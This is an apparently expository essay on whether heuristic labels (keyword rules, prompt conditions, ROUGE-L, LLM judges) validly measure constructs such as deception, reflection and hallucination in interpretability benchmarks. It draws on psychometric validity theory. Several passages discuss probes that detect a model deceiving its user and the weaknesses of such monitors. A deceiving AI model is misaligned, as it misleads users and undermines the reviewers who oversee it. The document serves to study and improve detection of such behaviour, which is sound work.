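# Construct validity of heuristic labels in interpretability benchmarks

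## What labels do in an interpretability benchmark

Interpretability researchers try to explain a neural network's behaviour from its internal workings. When a language model processes text, each layer of the network turns every token (a word or part of a word) into a long list of numbers, called activations. Researchers search these numbers for signs of properties such as whether the model is deceiving its user, how uncertain it is, or whether it has recognised that it is being tested. A benchmark for this work is a set of examples, each with an answer attached, such as "deceptive" or "honest". These answers are the labels, and a method scores well when its output matches them.

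Nobody can observe whether a model is deceiving someone, so most benchmarks rely on heuristic labels, which come from a rule, a prompt condition, an automatic metric or another language model rather than from direct knowledge of the property. The unobservable property is called the construct, and construct validity is the degree to which a measure reflects the construct that people take it to measure. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) traces this idea to a 1955 paper by the psychologists Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl.

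A label can track a surface cue instead of its construct. A surface cue is a feature of the text or its format that correlates with the construct in a dataset. Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026) give a toy example in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*. If every doctor in the training data is male and every male is a doctor, a neuron that responds to those examples could represent "doctor" or "male", and more data of the same kind can't determine which.

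### Probes, sparse autoencoders and steering

A probe is a small classifier that predicts a label from activations. The usual kind, a linear probe, consists of a direction w in activation space and scores an activation h as w·h. Training adjusts w until positive examples score high and negative ones low. A cruder method, difference-in-means, sets w to the average activation of the positive examples minus that of the negative ones. Both methods need a procedure that gives each input a value for the concept, which *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) calls a labelling function. A probe can therefore find only concepts that someone has already defined well enough to label.

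Training a sparse autoencoder (SAE) uses no labels. An SAE is a small network with one very wide hidden layer, which reconstructs an activation vector as a combination of a few features from a large learned set. The training penalises both poor reconstruction and the use of many features at once, and it produces thousands of unnamed features. Usually a language model reads the texts on which a feature is most active and writes a short feature description, such as "references to the Golden Gate Bridge".

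Steering changes the activations instead of reading them. While the model generates text, the researcher replaces the activation h with h + αw, where α sets the strength, and checks whether the output shifts in the expected way. The direction w can come from a probe, an SAE feature or a difference of means.

### How labels enter the score

Benchmarks usually summarise a detector's performance with AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. This is the probability that the detector scores a random positive example above a random negative one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Suppose a probe scores two deceptive answers at 0.9 and 0.4, and two honest answers at 0.6 and 0.1. It ranks three of the four deceptive-honest pairs correctly, so the AUROC is 0.75. If the labels on the answers scored 0.4 and 0.6 turn out to have been swapped, correcting them raises the AUROC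 to 1 without any change to the probe.

AUROC doesn't require a cut-off between "deceptive" and "honest", which makes it useful for comparing methods. Aletheia's Quest, a lie-detection competition described in *The Geometry of Lies* (2026), ranks its entrants by mean AUROC over ten held-out datasets.

Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AXBENCH*, compared probes, SAEs and steering in one benchmark. They took 500 concepts from a public list of SAE feature descriptions and had GPT-4o mini write texts that included each concept. For ordinary negative examples they used normal responses from the Gemma 2 models under study. Labels do three separate jobs in this design:

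- They train detectors, since the labelled texts fix the probe's direction.
- They score detectors, since labels on held-out texts decide the AUROC.
- They name features, since the description attached to an SAE feature decides which concept the benchmark tests it on.

The linear probe reached a mean AUROC of 0.940 and the SAE features 0.695. Much of that gap comes from relying on the features' descriptions. When Wu and colleagues instead picked whichever feature best separated the labelled training texts, the same SAEs reached 0.917. Some of the gain may come from features that respond to the style of generated text, because such features would also score well against the labels.

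That worry applies to the probe too. A text-only baseline that used word counts and no activations scored 0.914. GPT-4o mini wrote the positive examples and Gemma wrote the ordinary negatives, so a classifier could separate them by style rather than by the concept. Style can't be the full explanation, because the evaluation set also contains harder negatives from the language model generator, in which a related word appears in a different sense. Still, a reader who saw only the probe's score of 0.940 would probably overestimate how much the activations contributed.

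### Four sources of heuristic labels

Reasoning models write out long reasoning before they answer, and often interrupt it with "Wait" or "Let me check". *ReflCtrl* (Yan, Sun and colleagues, 2025) uses a keyword rule to label a reasoning step as self-reflection if it contains "wait", "let me check", "double-check" or "alternatively". It computes a difference-in-means direction from those labels and steers along it to shorten the reasoning. *From Emergence to Control* (Zhu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) focuses its analysis of self-reflection on "wait" alone.

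Other researchers use the same words to label a different construct. *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models* (2025) measures backtracking by the share of words that are "wait" or "hmm", while *Fantastic Reasoning Behaviors and Where to Find Them* (2025) counts "wait" as reflection and "alternatively" as backtracking. "Wait" itself seems to cover several behaviors. In *Internal states before wait modulate reasoning patterns*, Troitskii, Pal and colleagues (2025) found that internal features which raise or lower the probability of "wait" lead variously to restarting, recalling knowledge, expressing uncertainty and double-checking. A step that reads as a check can also have almost no effect. *Can Aha Moments Be Fake?* (2025) shows a verification step whose alteration changed the model's confidence in its answer by less than one part in a hundred billion.

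Yan and colleagues audited their keyword rule on 28,413 steps, using a language model as the judge. The two agreed on 87.3% of steps, but a rule that flagged nothing would have agreed on 82.7%, because the judge marked only 17.3% as the start of a reflection. The judge accepted 64.8% of the steps the keywords flagged, and the keywords caught 59.0% of the steps the judge marked. Part of the mismatch arises because the judge counted only the first step of each reflective stretch. Yan and colleagues reply that noisy labels still yield a usable direction, because the correct ones dominate the average. That is a fair defence of the labels as training data, but they also used the keywords to score part of the outcome. In two of the smaller models, strong steering cut tokens in keyword-flagged steps by 75 to 85%, against 34 to 44% in other steps. A direction that mainly suppressed the listed words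 could produce the same pattern.

**Condition labels** record the prompt or dataset that produced each example. In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) tell a model to pretend to be either an honest or a deceptive person, then give it the opening of a sentence, such as "The blue whale is the...". The probe learns to predict which instruction the model received. The opening is identical in both conditions and stops before the fact, so the probe can't use the wording of the response to distinguish them, and Natarajan and colleagues conclude that it detects deceptive intent. It might equally detect role-playing. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) reports that many existing lie-detection probes strongly track properties such as instruction compliance or response likelihood.

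**Automatic metrics** compare the model's answer with a reference answer. Research on hallucination (fluent but false output) often uses ROUGE-L, which measures the longest sequence of words that two texts share in the same order. *The Illusion of Progress* (2025) examines the common practice of labelling an answer a hallucination when its ROUGE-L score falls below 0.3.

**LLM judges and generators.** A language model can assign labels according to written instructions, or write examples to specification, as GPT-4o mini did for Wu and colleagues. When a model acts as the judge, much depends on how researchers define its categories and score its output. The judge in *CHORD* (2026) sorts answers into correct, hallucination and abstention, and the researchers then merge abstentions with correct answers. *The Illusion of Progress* uses a judge with nearly the same three categories but counts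 refusals as hallucinations. Two benchmarks presented as measures of hallucination can therefore give the answer "I don't know" opposite labels.

### Reliable labels that measure the wrong thing

Reliability is the degree to which repeated or parallel measurements give the same result. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (Chehbouni, Haddou et al., 2025) connects reliability to random error, which varies between runs, and validity to systematic error, which pushes results the same way each time. Repeating a measurement exposes random error but not systematic error, so, as *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) notes, a benchmark can reproduce the same score while missing part of its target.

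ROUGE-L is perfectly reliable, since it always gives the same score for the same two texts, but labels based on it can still be wrong. Suppose a question's reference answer is "Paris" and a model replies "The capital of France is Paris". One of the reply's six words matches, so precision is 1/6, recall is 1, and the F1 score that combines them is 2/7, or about 0.29. With a threshold of 0.3, this true answer is labeled a hallucination. If the reference is "the Treaty of Versailles" and the reply is "the Treaty of Vienna", three of four words match in order, so F1 is 0.75 and the false answer is labeled correct.

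This happens with real answers too. In one set of responses from the Mistral 7B model, *The Illusion of Progress* finds that answers over 100 tokens consistently fell below the threshold whether or not they were true. Length therefore predicted the label, and a detector could do well by following length. Detector scores did correlate with length, in one case at 0.894. Duplicating sentences in the answers, which added no information, raised AUROC on one question set from 0.852 to 0.964.

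Human judgement shows roughly how large the error is. Three annotators checked 200 answers and agreed well with one another. They confirmed 40.1% of the answers that ROUGE-L labelled as hallucinations, and 73.6% of those that an LLM judge labelled that way. The sample deliberately included cases where ROUGE-L and the judge conflicted, so these figures don't estimate error rates over all answers. They do show that ROUGE-L, though perfectly repeatable, is often wrong, and in a consistent direction.

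With the LLM judge's labels, false answers still tended to be longer, and simple length statistics were still competitive with more elaborate detectors, so the length effect isn't only an artefact of ROUGE-L. A surface cue can correlate with the construct itself in a given dataset, which is partly why such cues are so hard to spot.

### Encoded, decodable, used

Even with perfect labels, a claim that researchers have "found" a property M inside a network is ambiguous. Su and Zhang (2026) separate three meanings of this claim in *Encoding, Decodability, and Use*, which audits a drone-video benchmark.

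The activations *encode* M if knowing them reduces uncertainty about M. This definition does not involve a classifier.

M is *decodable* if some classifier from a stated family can recover it from the activations to within a stated error. The family matters because a nonlinear classifier may succeed where a linear one fails. M can be encoded without being decodable. For example, if M is drawn from a standard normal distribution and the activation holds only M², the activation determines the size of M but not its sign. The best guess at M is then always zero, with a mean squared error of 1, the same as without the activation.

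The network *uses* M if its output changes when someone intervenes to set M to a different value.

Su and Zhang use a two-variable example to show that decodability doesn't imply use. Suppose the activations hold two independent variables, M and Z, and the network outputs only the sign of Z. A probe can read M perfectly, yet setting M to any value leaves the output unchanged. If M were "this statement is false", the probe would detect false statements perfectly even though that information had no effect on the network's output.

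A high AUROC on held-out examples is evidence that a concept can be decoded from a network's activations, but it is little evidence that the network uses the concept. Sharkey and colleagues recommend treating probe results as hypotheses and testing them with interventions. In Wu and colleagues' results, a linear probe was among the best detectors, with an AUROC of 0.940, but steering along its direction scored only 0.098 on a scale from 0 to 2, compared with 0.165 for SAE features and 0.894 for prompting. An LLM judge rated the outputs, so this comparison also rests on heuristic labels. Poor steering doesn't prove that the network ignores the concept, because the probe may have found a direction that merely correlates with the one the network uses.

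All three definitions take M as given. In practice the researcher has a label in place of M. If that label tracks answer length, then answer length is what the activations encode, the probe decodes and the network perhaps uses. Interventions on the network can't fix this mismatch, because they test the role of whatever property the label tracks.

### Four views of what makes a label valid

Researchers disagree about what would justify treating a heuristic label as a measure of its construct. One view is that close agreement with judges people already trust is enough, which is roughly how Yan and colleagues defend their keywords. Another view, from psychological testing, is that a valid measure must agree with other measures of its construct (convergent evidence) and diverge from measures of different constructs (discriminant evidence). *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) applies this standard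 to AI evaluation. A stricter, causal view is that a label measures a property only if differences in the property cause differences in the label. The most pessimistic view is that nobody can yet label some properties with confidence. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) argues this about strategic deception, in which a system systematically tries to cause a false belief in order to bring about some outcome.

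## The view that agreement with trusted judges is enough

Researchers usually defend heuristic labels by arguing that they mostly agree with labels from a second source that readers already trust, which may be a person, a stronger language model or a different rule.

Labels from keyword lists and LLM judges have advantages. Anyone who runs a published keyword list over the same text gets the same labels, and researchers can publish an LLM judge's instructions in full. Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Reasoning in Thinking Language Models via Steering Vectors*, published the instructions they gave GPT-4o for dividing 500 reasoning chains into six behaviours, including backtracking and expressing uncertainty. The reasoning models they studied average about 28 sentences per response, so labelling by hand would have meant reading roughly 14,000 sentences. Hand labels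 also contain errors. *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* estimates that at least 3.3% of labels are wrong on average across ten widely used test sets, and at least 6% in the validation set of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs.

Benchmarks are also often used only to rank methods. A researcher choosing between a probe and an SAE needs the better one to score higher, and it matters much less if both scores are a few points too low. *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, an essay from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, argues that rankings are the main thing benchmarks have delivered. Rankings of image classifiers on ImageNet carry over to many other datasets, although accuracies differ even between similar ones. The ranking was the same on ImageNot, a dataset of noisy web data that resembles ImageNet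 only in size. For language models, though, adding weak models to a popular multi-task benchmark can change the order of the top models.

### Why random errors preserve a ranking

Suppose half the examples are truly positive, and each label has probability e of being wrong, whatever score the detector gives that example. Draw one example labelled positive and one labelled negative. The observed AUROC is the probability that the detector scores the first one higher. There are three cases:

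- Both labels are right, with probability (1 − e)². The detector ranks the pair correctly with probability A, the true AUROC.
- Both labels are wrong, with probability e². The pair is really the other way round, so the example labelled positive scores higher with probability 1 − A.
- Exactly one label is wrong, with probability 2e(1 − e). Both examples then belong to the same true class, and which one scores higher is a coin toss.

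Adding these up gives

observed AUROC = (1 − e)²A + e²(1 − A) + e(1 − e) = e + (1 − 2e)A.

With e = 0.1, true scores of 0.95 and 0.85 become 0.86 and 0.78. The gap shrinks from 0.10 to 0.08, but the better detector stays ahead, as it does for any e below one half. Haddad (2022), in *Noise tolerance of learning to rank under class-conditional label noise*, proves the same property for a family of scoring rules that includes AUROC. *Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption* (2016) covers one kind of noise whose rate varies between examples, and shows that maximising AUROC on the noisy labels still leads towards the best detector on clean labels. This result concerns the best possible detector, so it doesn't guarantee that any two imperfect detectors will be ranked correctly.

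Accuracy gaps shrink in the same way. Dorner and Hardt (2024), in *Don't Label Twice*, show that if labels are right with probability q, independently of the classifiers' own errors, a true accuracy gap of ε appears on average as (2q − 1)ε. They also consider how to use a fixed number of labels. If each label is right 90% of the time, taking the majority of three labels per example raises that to 97.2%, which widens the visible gap by a factor of 1.18. Labelling three times as many examples once each uses the same number of labels and helps more. In a standard bound on the chance of picking the wrong classifier, it has the same effect as widening the gap by a factor of √3, or about 1.73.

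Dorner and Hardt prove that one label per example is best once the budget is large enough, and a numerical search over more than four billion settings supports the same conclusion for small budgets. The conclusion can fail if label errors systematically favour the worse classifier, for instance because the labels and that classifier follow the same surface cue.

The number of labels matters most when the candidates are close. *How Many Labels Does Model Choice Need?* (Kuboyama, 2026) compared confidence scores, which are different ways of ranking the same image classifier predictions from most to least trustworthy. Finding the exact best score took 68% to 91% of a pool of 10,000 labels. Allowing a small tolerance reduced this to 50% to 67%, which is still thousands of labels. The human checks described below cover about a hundred examples each.

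### What researchers check in practice

*Fantastic Reasoning Behaviors and Where to Find Them* compares how GPT-5, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and a keyword list sort reasoning steps into reflection, backtracking and "others". Every pair of labellers agrees on more than 85% of steps, and GPT-5 and GPT-4o agree on about 94%. The paper then uses GPT-5's labels to determine which SAE features count as reflection features. On a set of 30 competition problems, steering with those features from one extreme of strength to the other raised the count of reflection steps from 58.6 to 166.9.

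Other researchers compare their judge with people. In *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering*, Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) use a Llama model to sort steered responses into normal, related to the target concept, and corrupted (nonsensical). One person relabelled 102 responses and agreed with the judge on 94% of them. The judge had called half of these responses corrupted, and gibberish is easy to recognise. It is harder to tell whether the concept is present, and the person disagreed with the judge on four of the 25 responses it had called normal. These disagreements matter because the study's measure of steering depends on how often the concept appears.

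McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, also measured how well people agree with each other. GPT-4o labelled both the training and the test data for whether a conversation could lead to significant harm. The researchers then rated 20 examples from each of six test datasets, with two raters per example. They agreed with GPT-4o on 86.7% of cases and with one another on only 77.6%. For a construct this vague, that is decent evidence that GPT-4o's interpretation is close to the one most people would settle on. However, GPT-4o had already removed the cases it found ambiguous, so the raters saw a relatively easy sample.

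### Agreement by chance

As the keyword audit by Yan and colleagues showed, raw agreement looks better than it is when one class is rare. Suppose two labellers each mark 10% of steps as reflection, entirely at random. They both say yes on 1% of steps and both say no on 81%, so they agree on 82% without knowing anything. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

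Kappa is 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. If these two labellers agreed on 90% of steps, kappa would be (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), which is about 0.44.

Most of the studies above publish enough figures to calculate kappa, at least roughly. The table also includes the keyword audit. The values for McKenzie and colleagues assume that each labeller called half the cases high-stakes, because the researchers had balanced the datasets.

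| Comparison | Raw agreement | Approximate kappa |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Yan and colleagues: keywords and LLM judge | 87.3% | 0.54 |
| McKenzie and colleagues: GPT-4o and people | 86.7% | 0.73 |
| McKenzie and colleagues: two people | 77.6% | 0.55 |
| Gao and colleagues: LLM judge and one person | 94% | 0.91 |

The first two rows have almost the same raw agreement but quite different kappas, because reflection steps are rare in one dataset and high-stakes cases make up half of the other. The kappa for Gao and colleagues is high partly because they sampled many corrupted responses.

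*Fantastic Reasoning Behaviors* doesn't report how often each label occurs, so its 85% agreement is hard to interpret. If every labeller put 80% of steps under "others" and 10% under each of the two remaining labels, chance agreement would be 66%. Kappa would then be 0.56 for 85% agreement and 0.82 for 94%.

How much damage does a low kappa do to a ranking? Treat one labeller as the truth, and suppose that both mark the same share of cases and that the errors are random within each true class. Counting pairs as before then gives

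observed AUROC = 0.5 + κ × (true AUROC − 0.5).

With a kappa of 0.44, true scores of 0.95 and 0.85 become about 0.70 and 0.66. The order is still correct, but the gap shrinks to less than half its size, so the benchmark needs many more examples to detect it. As long as the errors are random, a low kappa is therefore mostly a reason to collect more labels, which cheap labels make possible.

### Errors that labellers share

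A more serious objection is that labellers can agree because they make the same mistakes. If two labellers each get 10% of cases wrong on a yes-or-no question and their errors are independent, they agree on 82% of cases, with both right on 81% and both wrong on 1%. If their errors are identical, they agree on 100%. Kappa doesn't correct for shared errors, because it rises along with raw agreement. Psychologists would call part of this agreement method variance, because it comes from how the labellers measure rather than what they measure.

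The labellers in *Fantastic Reasoning Behaviors* could easily make the same errors, because the judging prompt contains only a single reasoning step. Whether a step abandons the current approach depends on what that approach was, which the prompt doesn't include. The judge therefore has to rely largely on the step's wording, which is also all the keyword list uses. The 94% agreement between GPT-5 and GPT-4o might mean that both are good at the task or that two models from one company have similar tendencies, and the percentage alone doesn't show which.

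Agreement within one study also can't reveal that different studies define their labels differently, as in the disagreement over "wait". Another example is the remark "That might be a stretch, though", from a riddle solution that Venhoff and colleagues print. GPT-4o labels it as expressing uncertainty, but the judging instructions in *Fantastic Reasoning Behaviors* count stating uncertainty as part of reflection.

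Venhoff and colleagues acknowledge that GPT-4o sometimes missed behaviours or marked them wrongly, and they suggest using several models or human validation. Using several models helps only to the extent that their errors differ. Human validation has a similar weakness if the person repeats the judge's task. Gao and colleagues told their annotator to follow the same protocol and definitions as the judge, so a flaw in the definitions would affect both the annotator's labels and the judge's. In their case this probably isn't a big problem, because a reader can see whether a response relates to a concept.

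### Hard cases and new data

Someone who holds this view can reply that researchers can look for shared errors. One way is to have people check cases where a cue is present without the construct, or the reverse, instead of a random sample, in which the two usually occur together.

McKenzie and colleagues wrote about 100 difficult prompts for this purpose. They had already found that GPT-4o's first synthetic examples relied too much on particular words, and had filtered out the worst cases. The handwritten prompts showed that some cues remained. The probe flagged a harmless question about collecting a food delivery through emergency exit doors, but stopped flagging it when the researchers deleted "emergency". Ethical-sounding language could also make the probe miss prompts it should have flagged, such as those advocating "responsible money laundering". Twenty random examples per dataset could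 easily have missed both problems.

The other check is transfer to new data. A probe that had learned only the phrasing of its synthetic training set should do badly on text from elsewhere. McKenzie and colleagues tested theirs on six outside datasets, including medical reports, social media posts and conversations involving software tools. Mean AUROC fell from above 0.99 on synthetic test data to about 0.916, which is still high. A text-only baseline did far worse on the outside datasets, even though a word-count classifier had reached 88.9% accuracy on the training data. The probe had evidently learned more than the vocabulary of its training set.

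Transfer is weaker evidence about the labels. GPT-4o labelled the outside datasets too, with the same prompt, so a probe could succeed on them even if it had learned GPT-4o's misreading of "high-stakes". McKenzie and colleagues concede that their probes may have learned GPT-4o's interpretation of the term. The steering results in *Fantastic Reasoning Behaviors* have the same limitation. Features chosen on mathematics problems also changed the amount of reflection on science and logic questions, raising it from 35.56 to 51.00 on one logic benchmark. This shows that the features affect something stable across subjects, but as with the steering by Yan and colleagues, that could just be the use of certain phrases.

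Combining the two checks, by using new data labelled by people who had more information than the judge, would be more convincing. That is expensive, so some researchers label a small sample by hand and use it to correct the judge's errors statistically. The essay from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems reports that when the models under test are at least as good as the judge, even the best correction is worth no more than doubling the number of human labels. Correction also requires people who can recognise the construct. They can tell whether a response mentions a concept, but someone looking for deceptive intent in a transcript may have only the same words to go on as the judge.

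## The view that validity takes a pattern of evidence

Psychologists faced the same difficulty with personality tests. In *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, Cronbach and Meehl (1955) imagine a researcher who suspects that patients who count the dots in a certain test figure are compulsively rigid, and who checks this against a psychiatrist's ratings. One patient doesn't count the dots, but the psychiatrist calls him rigid, partly because he straightened a crooked desk blotter. Counting dots may be just as good a sign of rigidity as straightening blotters. The psychiatrist's rating is then another fallible measure, and its agreement with dot counting doesn't establish what either of them measures.

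In Cronbach and Meehl's alternative, a construct gets its meaning from the laws that connect it to other constructs and to things people can observe. Together, these laws form a nomological network. At least some of them must involve observations, so that the network makes predictions that can fail. To validate a test, a researcher assumes that it measures the construct, works out what else should then be true, and checks whether it is.

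Suppose scores on a test correlate at 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when someone tells them they have failed an exam. The test might measure proneness to anxiety, or it might measure academic ambition. Further studies find correlations of 0.45 with fraternity brothers' ratings of tenseness, 0.55 with the loss of mental efficiency after painful electric shocks, and 0.68 with an existing anxiety scale. Correlations with social class and vocational aim are negligible, although a test of ambition should show some. None of these results would be convincing alone, but together they fit anxiety much better than ambition.

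Another of Cronbach and Meehl's examples resembles a condition label. The psychologists Thurstone and Chave tested a scale of attitudes towards the church by comparing church members with people who didn't attend. Members should score higher on average, but the two groups should overlap, because attendance isn't the same as attitude. Cronbach and Meehl conclude that matching group membership too closely counts against a test. The same reasoning applies to a deception probe scored by whether the model was told to pretend to be deceptive. A model given that instruction may sometimes fail to deceive, and a model told to be honest may mislead. If a probe separates the two conditions with an AUROC of 1, it is probably detecting the instruction.

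Cronbach and Meehl also put rough limits on validity by squaring correlations, which gives the share of variance that two measures have in common. If someone defines creativity as independent of knowledge, and a creativity test correlates at 0.40 with arithmetic knowledge, then at least 16% of the test's reliable variance has nothing to do with creativity. For the hallucination detector whose scores correlated with answer length at 0.894, the same calculation gives about 80%. However, that variance is irrelevant only if hallucination is independent of length, and false answers in the same study tended to be longer. Interpreting the correlation therefore requires some theory of how hallucination relates to length.

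A measure can become better than the standard people first used to check it. People originally trusted thermometers because the readings matched what felt hot. Thermometers later replaced touch as the standard because they gave more regular results, such as stable melting points, and because physicists developed a theory of heat that explained the readings. A probe trained on crude labels could also improve on them. But the evidence for thermometers came from melting points and gas pressures, which didn't depend on touch. A probe that researchers score only against the kind of label it was trained on has no such independent evidence.

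### Six aspects of one label

*Validity of Psychological Assessment* (Messick, 1995) treats validity as an overall judgement about whether evidence and theory support what people infer from a score and do with it. A measure can go wrong in two ways, by leaving out part of the construct (construct underrepresentation) or by picking up something extra (construct-irrelevant variance). For example, clues in the format of a question add construct-irrelevant variance when they let people answer correctly without the relevant ability. Surface cues in a benchmark likewise let a detector score well without detecting the construct.

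Messick divides the evidence into six aspects. The table applies them to Yan and colleagues' rule, which labels self-reflection by keywords such as "wait".

| Aspect | What it covers | The keyword label |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Content | Whether the measure is relevant to the construct and represents all of it | The list misses reflection in other words. |
| Substantive | Whether the process in the theory really takes place | A step can contain "double-check" without checking anything. |
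| Structural | Whether the scoring fits the structure of the construct | One keyword is enough, so a passing "wait" counts as much as a full recalculation. |
| Generalizability | Whether scores mean the same thing across groups, settings and tasks | A model that reasons in Chinese would score near zero however much it reflected. |
| External | Whether scores relate as expected to other measures | Labelled steps should often precede corrections, and the label shouldn't merely follow expressions of uncertainty. |
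| Consequential | What happens when people use the scores, especially harm that comes from invalidity | A developer who suppresses labelled steps to save tokens may remove useful checks, or only the words. |

The audit by Yan and colleagues covers part of the external aspect and gives some evidence about content. It gives little evidence about the substantive aspect, because their judge also worked from the text. Testing that aspect requires altering a step and seeing whether the answer changes, as *Can Aha Moments Be Fake?* does.

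Messick lets researchers leave out some forms of evidence if they can defend the omission and have both convergent and discriminant evidence. Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske had published a way to test for both together in 1959. Messick's flexibility is sensible, but it leaves researchers with a long list of forms of evidence and no obvious place to start.

### The argument from a probe score to a decision

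Kane (1990), in *An Argument-based Approach to Validation*, complains that advice to gather many kinds of evidence encourages people to gather whatever is easiest. Kane proposes writing down every inference and assumption between a score and its intended use, which he calls the interpretive argument. The evidence for it makes up the validity argument, which Kane says should concentrate on the most doubtful assumptions.

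Kane's example is an algebra test used to place students in either calculus or a remedial course. This use assumes that calculus requires algebra, that the test measures the right algebra skills without large systematic errors, and that the cut-off is in the right place. It also assumes that the remedial course works. An accurate algebra test would be useless for placement if students learned nothing in the remedial course, and research on the test alone would not reveal this problem.

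"This probe detects deception" hides a similar chain. Suppose a company takes a probe like the one by Natarajan and colleagues, trained on prompts that tell a model to pretend to be honest or deceptive, and uses it to choose which of a chatbot's answers a person should review. The company then relies on five claims:

1. The probe scores training examples from the deceptive prompt higher than those from the honest prompt.
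2. It does the same for new examples produced in the same way.
3. Examples from the deceptive prompt involve deception, those from the honest prompt don't, and the probe isn't relying on some other difference between them.
4. Deception in ordinary use produces the same pattern in the activations as deception on instruction.
5. Scores above the chosen threshold justify a reviewer's time, and scores below it justify leaving an answer unchecked.

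The training results establish the first claim, and a high AUROC on held-out examples supports the second. Both claims would be just as true if the label were "playing a dishonest character". The third claim depends entirely on whether the label is valid, and a higher AUROC does not support it. The fourth also depends on the label, because testing the probe on uninstructed deception requires examples of it with trustworthy labels.

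The fifth claim is more sensitive to label errors than a ranking of detectors, which random errors may leave unchanged. Suppose 5% of the examples labelled honest are really deceptive, at random, and the company wants the probe to flag at most 1% of "honest" examples. A perfect detector would flag all the mislabelled examples and appear to have a false alarm rate of 5%. To get down to 1%, the company would have to raise the threshold until the detector flagged only a fifth of the mislabelled examples. Since these resemble the other deceptive examples, the detector would then miss about 80% of all deceptive examples.

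### What benchmark authors report

In *Measuring what Matters* (2025), Bean, Kearns and colleagues applied these standards to AI evaluation on a large scale. They started with 46,114 articles from six leading conferences in machine learning and language processing. A keyword search reduced these to 2,189, and GPT-4o mini screened out all but 522. Twenty-nine expert reviewers then selected 445 that introduced or substantially changed a benchmark for language models, and recorded how each benchmark defined, measured and interpreted its target.

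Of the 445 articles, 78.2% defined what they were measuring, but 47.8% of those definitions were contested. Only 16.0% of the articles used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. LLM judges scored at least some of the answers in 17.1% of the benchmarks, and language models generated at least some of the test items in 31.2%.

Bean and colleagues found that 53.4% of the articles offered evidence that their benchmark validly measured its target. This figure could easily give too favourable an impression, because it includes articles that suggested their design captured users' intentions better, as well as those that used real-world tasks. Some of this evidence is closer to what Cronbach and Meehl warned against when they wrote that "rationalization is not construct validation".

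The percentages also depend on the reviewers' judgement. Two people reviewed each of 46 randomly chosen articles, and their mean Brennan–Prediger kappa was 0.524. This statistic is like Cohen's kappa but calculates chance agreement as if every category were equally likely. A value of 0.524 suggests moderate agreement, so small differences between the percentages don't mean much.

Bean and colleagues reviewed benchmarks of what language models can do, whereas an interpretability benchmark compares methods for looking inside them. Much of their checklist still applies to labels. They recommend defining the phenomenon precisely and measuring its components separately, which for "wait" would mean separate labels for restarting, double-checking and expressing uncertainty. They also recommend validating any automated parsing of a model's output for accuracy, consistency and bias, and this applies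 to a keyword rule, which is a very simple parser.

The checklist also advises against reducing subjective labels to a single value. McKenzie and colleagues' raters often disagreed about the high-stakes conversations. A benchmark could keep both ratings for these conversations, so researchers could check whether a probe's errors fall mostly on cases that people also find hard to classify.

The item on error analysis is the most relevant to surface cues. Benchmark authors should check whether failures correlate with something other than the target. McKenzie and colleagues did this informally when they tested their probe's response to the word "emergency". Bean and colleagues don't expect any benchmark to satisfy every item, but they recommend that authors publish the completed checklist and explain any items they skipped.

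### Which theory of validity suits AI

*Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks* (Freiesleben, 2026) compares the theories behind such advice. The psychologist Denny Borsboom's causal account requires that a construct exist and cause differences in the scores. Freiesleben considers this too demanding for language models, since it isn't clear what it would mean for a model to possess reasoning rather than behave as if it reasoned. Messick and Kane avoid the problem by focusing on whether evidence supports an interpretation, but Freiesleben thinks they give little help in working out what a word like "reasoning" means, and therefore prefers Cronbach and Meehl's network.

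One possible reply is that interpretability could show that a construct such as reasoning exists by finding the parts of a model that produce it. Freiesleben answers that interpretability has so far succeeded mostly with narrow things, such as particular places or addition. The approach also risks circularity, because researchers need valid labels of deception to recognise the part of a model that represents it.

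In Freiesleben's procedure, researchers first specify how the construct relates to particular tasks and to other constructs, and then build and check a benchmark for each task. Next, they combine the benchmark results into a score for each capability and compare the correlations between scores with the predictions. For reasoning, a well-supported theory of human abilities predicts a positive correlation with working memory, and other research suggests almost none with emotional intelligence. If the results conflict with the predictions, researchers must decide whether to change the benchmarks or the theory. Freiesleben would usually suspect the benchmarks first, because methods for validating them are still immature.

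Mechanistic Validity, a framework published as a website, applies similar ideas to circuits, which are groups of components that together carry out a computation in a network. Its central rule is that a claim is only as strong as its weakest kind of support. Mechanistic Validity's *The Five Validity Types* separates these kinds as follows:

- Construct validity concerns whether the claim involves a coherent concept.
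- Measurement validity concerns whether the instrument is trustworthy.
- Internal validity concerns whether the component really performs the computation.
- External validity concerns whether the result holds in other conditions.
- Interpretive validity concerns whether the evidence justifies the explanation.

In one example of a measurement failure, a test swaps internal states between inputs and counts how often the output changes as predicted. Random vectors score 0.44 on this test, so a score of 0.48 is weaker evidence than it looks on its own. According to the framework, no published interpretability paper has yet earned its top verdict, "Validated".

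Standard probing gets the lowest verdict, "Proposed". Mechanistic Validity's *Case Study* on probing lists seven things that should be true if a model represents a concept. For example, the probe should work on new kinds of text, it should beat a probe trained on random labels, and changing the activations along its direction should change behaviour. A successful probe confirms only that the concept is decodable, and most papers leave at least four of the seven untested. The case study also includes a table for comparing several methods across several concepts, which is empty because standard probing uses one method on one concept at a time.

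### Working without an established theory

Critics of this approach can point out that psychologists had decades of research on reasoning and anxiety to build on, while nobody has a comparable theory of deception or test awareness in language models. Theories about people may not transfer to models. *Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models* (2023) argues that the constructs that apply to language models might not overlap at all with those that apply to people.

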